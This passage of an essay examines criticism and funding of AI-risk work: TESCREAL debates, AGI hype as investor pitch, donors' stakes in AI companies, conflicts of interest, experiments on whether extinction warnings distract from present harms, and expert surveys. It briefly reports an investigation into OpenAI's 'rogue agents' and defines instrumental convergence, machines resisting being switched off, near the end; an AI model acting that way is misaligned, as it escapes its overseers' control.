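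Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. If 80 percent of a community accepted each of the seven beliefs independently, only 21 percent (0.8⁷) would accept all seven. The beliefs tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but most members could still reject at least one. Torres sometimes draws such distinctions too. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) separates Thiel, who wants to keep his body and make it immortal, from people who would like digital minds to replace humanity.

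Brennan's other main reply is about longtermists' conduct. Torres sees danger in their thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan answers that moral philosophers have always argued over repugnant cases, and that every social movement does the things Torres complains about, such as raising money and talking to governments. On Bankman-Fried, Brennan writes that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. That is a fair defence of their morals, but the condemnation came too late to be much evidence of good oversight.

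Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to kill everybody within thirty years, whichever moral theory they hold. This seems right about priorities. The TESCREAL label helps trace where ideas and money came from, because the same few people appear repeatedly at the conferences and on the donor lists. It is a poor guide to policy, since people under the label disagree about whether anyone should build advanced AI at all.

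Critics of the singularity organisations also need donors. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, written in November after Democrats had made gains in the midterm elections, Torres (2026) reported that an anti-TESCREAL institute was in preparation and might influence young progressives entering Congress. Torres invited readers to get in touch about funding it. Gebru's institute began in 2021 with grants from large foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Torres once worked for the other side, as a research assistant on Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Anyone who dismisses MIRI because of Moskovitz's money would also have to dismiss the new institute once it had a donor, and would learn nothing about AI by dismissing either.

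### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

The charge soon spread from charities to companies. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that appeals to the technology industry because it reduces every problem to a technical one, promises endless growth, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. A Lawfare essay on Becker's argument compares AGI to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists promised to find for the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II while he squandered his realm's money. The comparison suits promises of immortality but suits AI itself less well, because the alchemists never produced any gold, and AI companies have products that customers pay for.

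In December 2025 the literary scholar O'Sullivan argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that warnings of catastrophe are useful to the people who issue them. An executive who says that AGI could destroy humanity, and that somebody will build it anyway, makes himself look indispensable. He can then ask for enormous investment and light regulation, and justify his speed by pointing to less careful rivals. His safety team gives the company moral cover. O'Sullivan also noticed that forecasters keep placing AGI five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify spending now and far enough away to delay accountability.

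O'Sullivan's best evidence is the fight over OpenAI in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them along with Altman. He was back within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board, which had a duty to humanity, had lost to people with money at stake, much as O'Sullivan would predict. The complaint that forecasts keep receding is less convincing now that AI agents can do so much paid professional work.

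An executive's motives also have no bearing on warnings from people who don't sell AI. O'Sullivan says the early theorists around Yudkowsky wrote something like medieval theology, cut off from the development of AI. Yet he concedes that they "clarified questions of control, ethics and long-term risk" and so helped later work on policy. Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged the theorists' method more harshly.

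Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (September 2026) applies the charge to Musk's company SpaceX, which also develops AI. SpaceX had sold shares to the public that June and was worth more than $2 trillion. She writes that much of its pitch to investors depends on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. In her view, a "cult of AI" has taken hold among billionaires, who want to replace human labour and democracy. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also finds that companies have made claims about AGI central to their sales pitch.

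Maréchal describes AGI as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", which goes far beyond the usual definition and makes the claim easy to mock. Her point about investors is stronger. Investors have some protections that the Singularity Institute's donors lacked. A company selling shares to the public must publish a prospectus, and buyers can sue over false statements of fact in it. They also see the company's revenue every few months. But a forecast of superintelligence is an opinion about the future, which is much harder to sue over. Investors can also profit from a promise that never comes true, by selling their shares to somebody who still believes it. Donors can't, so they have more reason to ask whether the promise is sound.

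### Who pays for work on AI risk

A few wealthy donors still fund much of the work on AI risk, and several of their fortunes now rise and fall with the value of AI companies. The figures below are the best available, but they cover different years and causes.

| Funder | Source of the money | Amount on record |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largely Dustin Moskovitz | About $1 billion for all causes in 2025 |
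| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Largely Jaan Tallinn | About $34 million in 2025, 86 percent of it for AI |
| Future of Life Institute | Largely Vitalik Buterin | $650 million from Buterin in 2021 |
| AI Safety Fund | Supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies | No comparable total |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Anthropic shares | A pledge worth $112 billion, for causes not yet settled |
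| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, as planned | About $75 billion at the company's first market value |

Coefficient Giving's total comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, which does not show how much went to AI because some of the grants are not public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's share works out at about $29 million, based on *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The totals can't simply be added because funders also give to one another. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an updated version of the digest, warns that some of its rows may count the same money twice.

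Recipients often rely on the same few funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces a research group's funding commitments for 2025 and names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI companies' own fund. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

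Much larger sums may follow. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported in November that Anthropic had gone public at a value of $1.5 trillion and that its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Spending 1 percent of that pledge on AI risk would provide $1.12 billion, about 38 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI in 2025. Employees will also have money to give, though many can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for some of it too. Coefficient Giving is now advertising for founders, whereas in 2000 Yudkowsky had to look for a donor rich enough to end his money worries. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start new AI safety projects on problems "that no one owns".

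All this money depends on share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would cut the co-founders' pledge to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI.

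A long list of donors gives a charity less security if their fortunes depend on the same companies. Suppose a charity has five funders, each with a 10 percent chance of running out of money. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five fortunes depend on the same companies, it could be as high as 10 percent. The charity would also have reason to soften its criticism of those companies, because the money that pays its staff depends on their success.

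### When a funder's interest is a reason for doubt

Political opponents have noticed these ties. In September 2026, Bass (2026) called on X for a congressional investigation into what he called the "Anthropic Network". By his count, Moskovitz's foundation held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early the previous year, and funded most of the organisations that warn about AI. He argued that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, therefore couldn't risk harming the company, and concluded that it was "on Anthropic's payroll". His own account doesn't support that conclusion. It describes an indirect tie, in which Anthropic's shares enrich a donor, the donor's foundation supports other groups, and those groups support METR. Such a tie can still influence people.

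Bass also says the network sells both the fear of AI and the cure for it. Someone who accepts this could call a frightening report about Anthropic publicity and a reassuring one loyalty, so neither report can be evidence for the accusation.

How much a funder's interest matters depends on whether anyone can check the claim. Take a warning that outsiders have to accept on trust. Bayes' theorem gives

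odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance of danger. An independent expert would give a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 47 percent. An expert whose job depends on there being a danger might give a warning 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, so the same warning should raise the estimate only to 14 percent. But if this second expert says there is nothing to fear, the estimate should drop to under 3 percent, because people seldom argue against their own interests without a reason.

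Readers can skip this calculation for a proof or an experiment and look at the work itself. Anyone can repeat METR's analysis of OpenAI's falling prediction errors, for example, because it used figures that OpenAI had published. But METR based its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before on internal data, so most readers have to trust METR and should care who pays for it.

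A funder's interest still affects which experiments people do and which results they publish. Suppose a funder pays for twenty independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test appears to find the effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the researchers publish only a positive result, readers can check every line of the paper and still be misled. Researchers can largely prevent this by registering their plans in advance and publishing all the results.

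People's interests are also a poor guide to what they will say. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) looked at political donations by staff at the AI companies and found that OpenAI's workers had sided with their direct competitor in an argument partly about safety regulation.

These criticisms don't settle how seriously to take a warning that nobody has checked. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper about risk assessment, answers a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. As its title suggests, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious study. This is a good reason to consider a warning even from someone who stands to gain from it, but it doesn't justify funding whoever issued the warning, since a funder could pay independent specialists to examine the claim instead.

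### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru, Crary, O'Sullivan and *Nature* all accuse people who warn of existential risk from AI of drawing attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument is that talk of extinction increases investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future, and that these effects distract from present harm.

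Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They add that funding could increase for both present and future problems, and that academics and others with nothing to sell also signed the best-known statement on the risk of extinction. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in this conclusion. His job matters little here because the paper relies on reasoning that readers can judge for themselves, not on his account of what policymakers say in private.

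The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), for which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

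| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived ability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived ability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Perceived impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

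After correction for the many comparisons, only three of these results were statistically significant: both figures in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in the second. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. The headlines made people worry more about extinction but did not consistently make them worry less about anything else.

Only the second study's result, a fall of 0.42 on a ten-point scale, supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to repeat the earlier ones, and it found a small rise instead. Judging by its published P-value, its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the second and third studies is a fall of about 0.16. So the headlines may distract people slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

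The experiments are weaker evidence about money and laws. A participant can rate every danger higher, but a legislature that spends an hour on one bill has an hour less for the others. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention still unknown. O'Sullivan's complaint is mostly about those effects. To test it, someone would have to follow budgets and bills over several years and estimate what they would have looked like without the warnings.

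### What AI researchers and voters believe

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute had few impressive endorsements. Surveys now provide some evidence of what specialists think, including many who have never taken money from a singularity donor. Hoes and Gilardi cite one in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. This is far below the near-certainty Yudkowsky and Soares express, but much too high to call the worry a fringe belief.

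That survey also has a funding tie, because Katja Grace, who led it, ran a research project that MIRI sponsored at the time. She and her colleagues published the questions, so anyone can check the wording for bias. Bias in who answered is harder to rule out, because only about one in five of the invited researchers replied, and those who worried about AI may have been more willing to do so.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares 120 AI experts with 400 registered American voters. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, from discrimination and job losses to an arms race and extinction. The voters considered the dangers more likely and more serious than the experts did, and wanted slower development. The public's greater alarm is weak evidence about AI, since most voters have no special knowledge of it. But the survey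 shows that people can worry about present and future dangers together, and want governments to deal with both.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent, a split much like the one between Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011. Some objected to the whole framing, including one who wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a view close to Maréchal's.

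Only 21 percent of these experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because specialists dismiss the danger without having studied it, as a singularity advocate might argue, or because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by teaching the ideas to a random half of a group of experts and then asking everyone the same questions.
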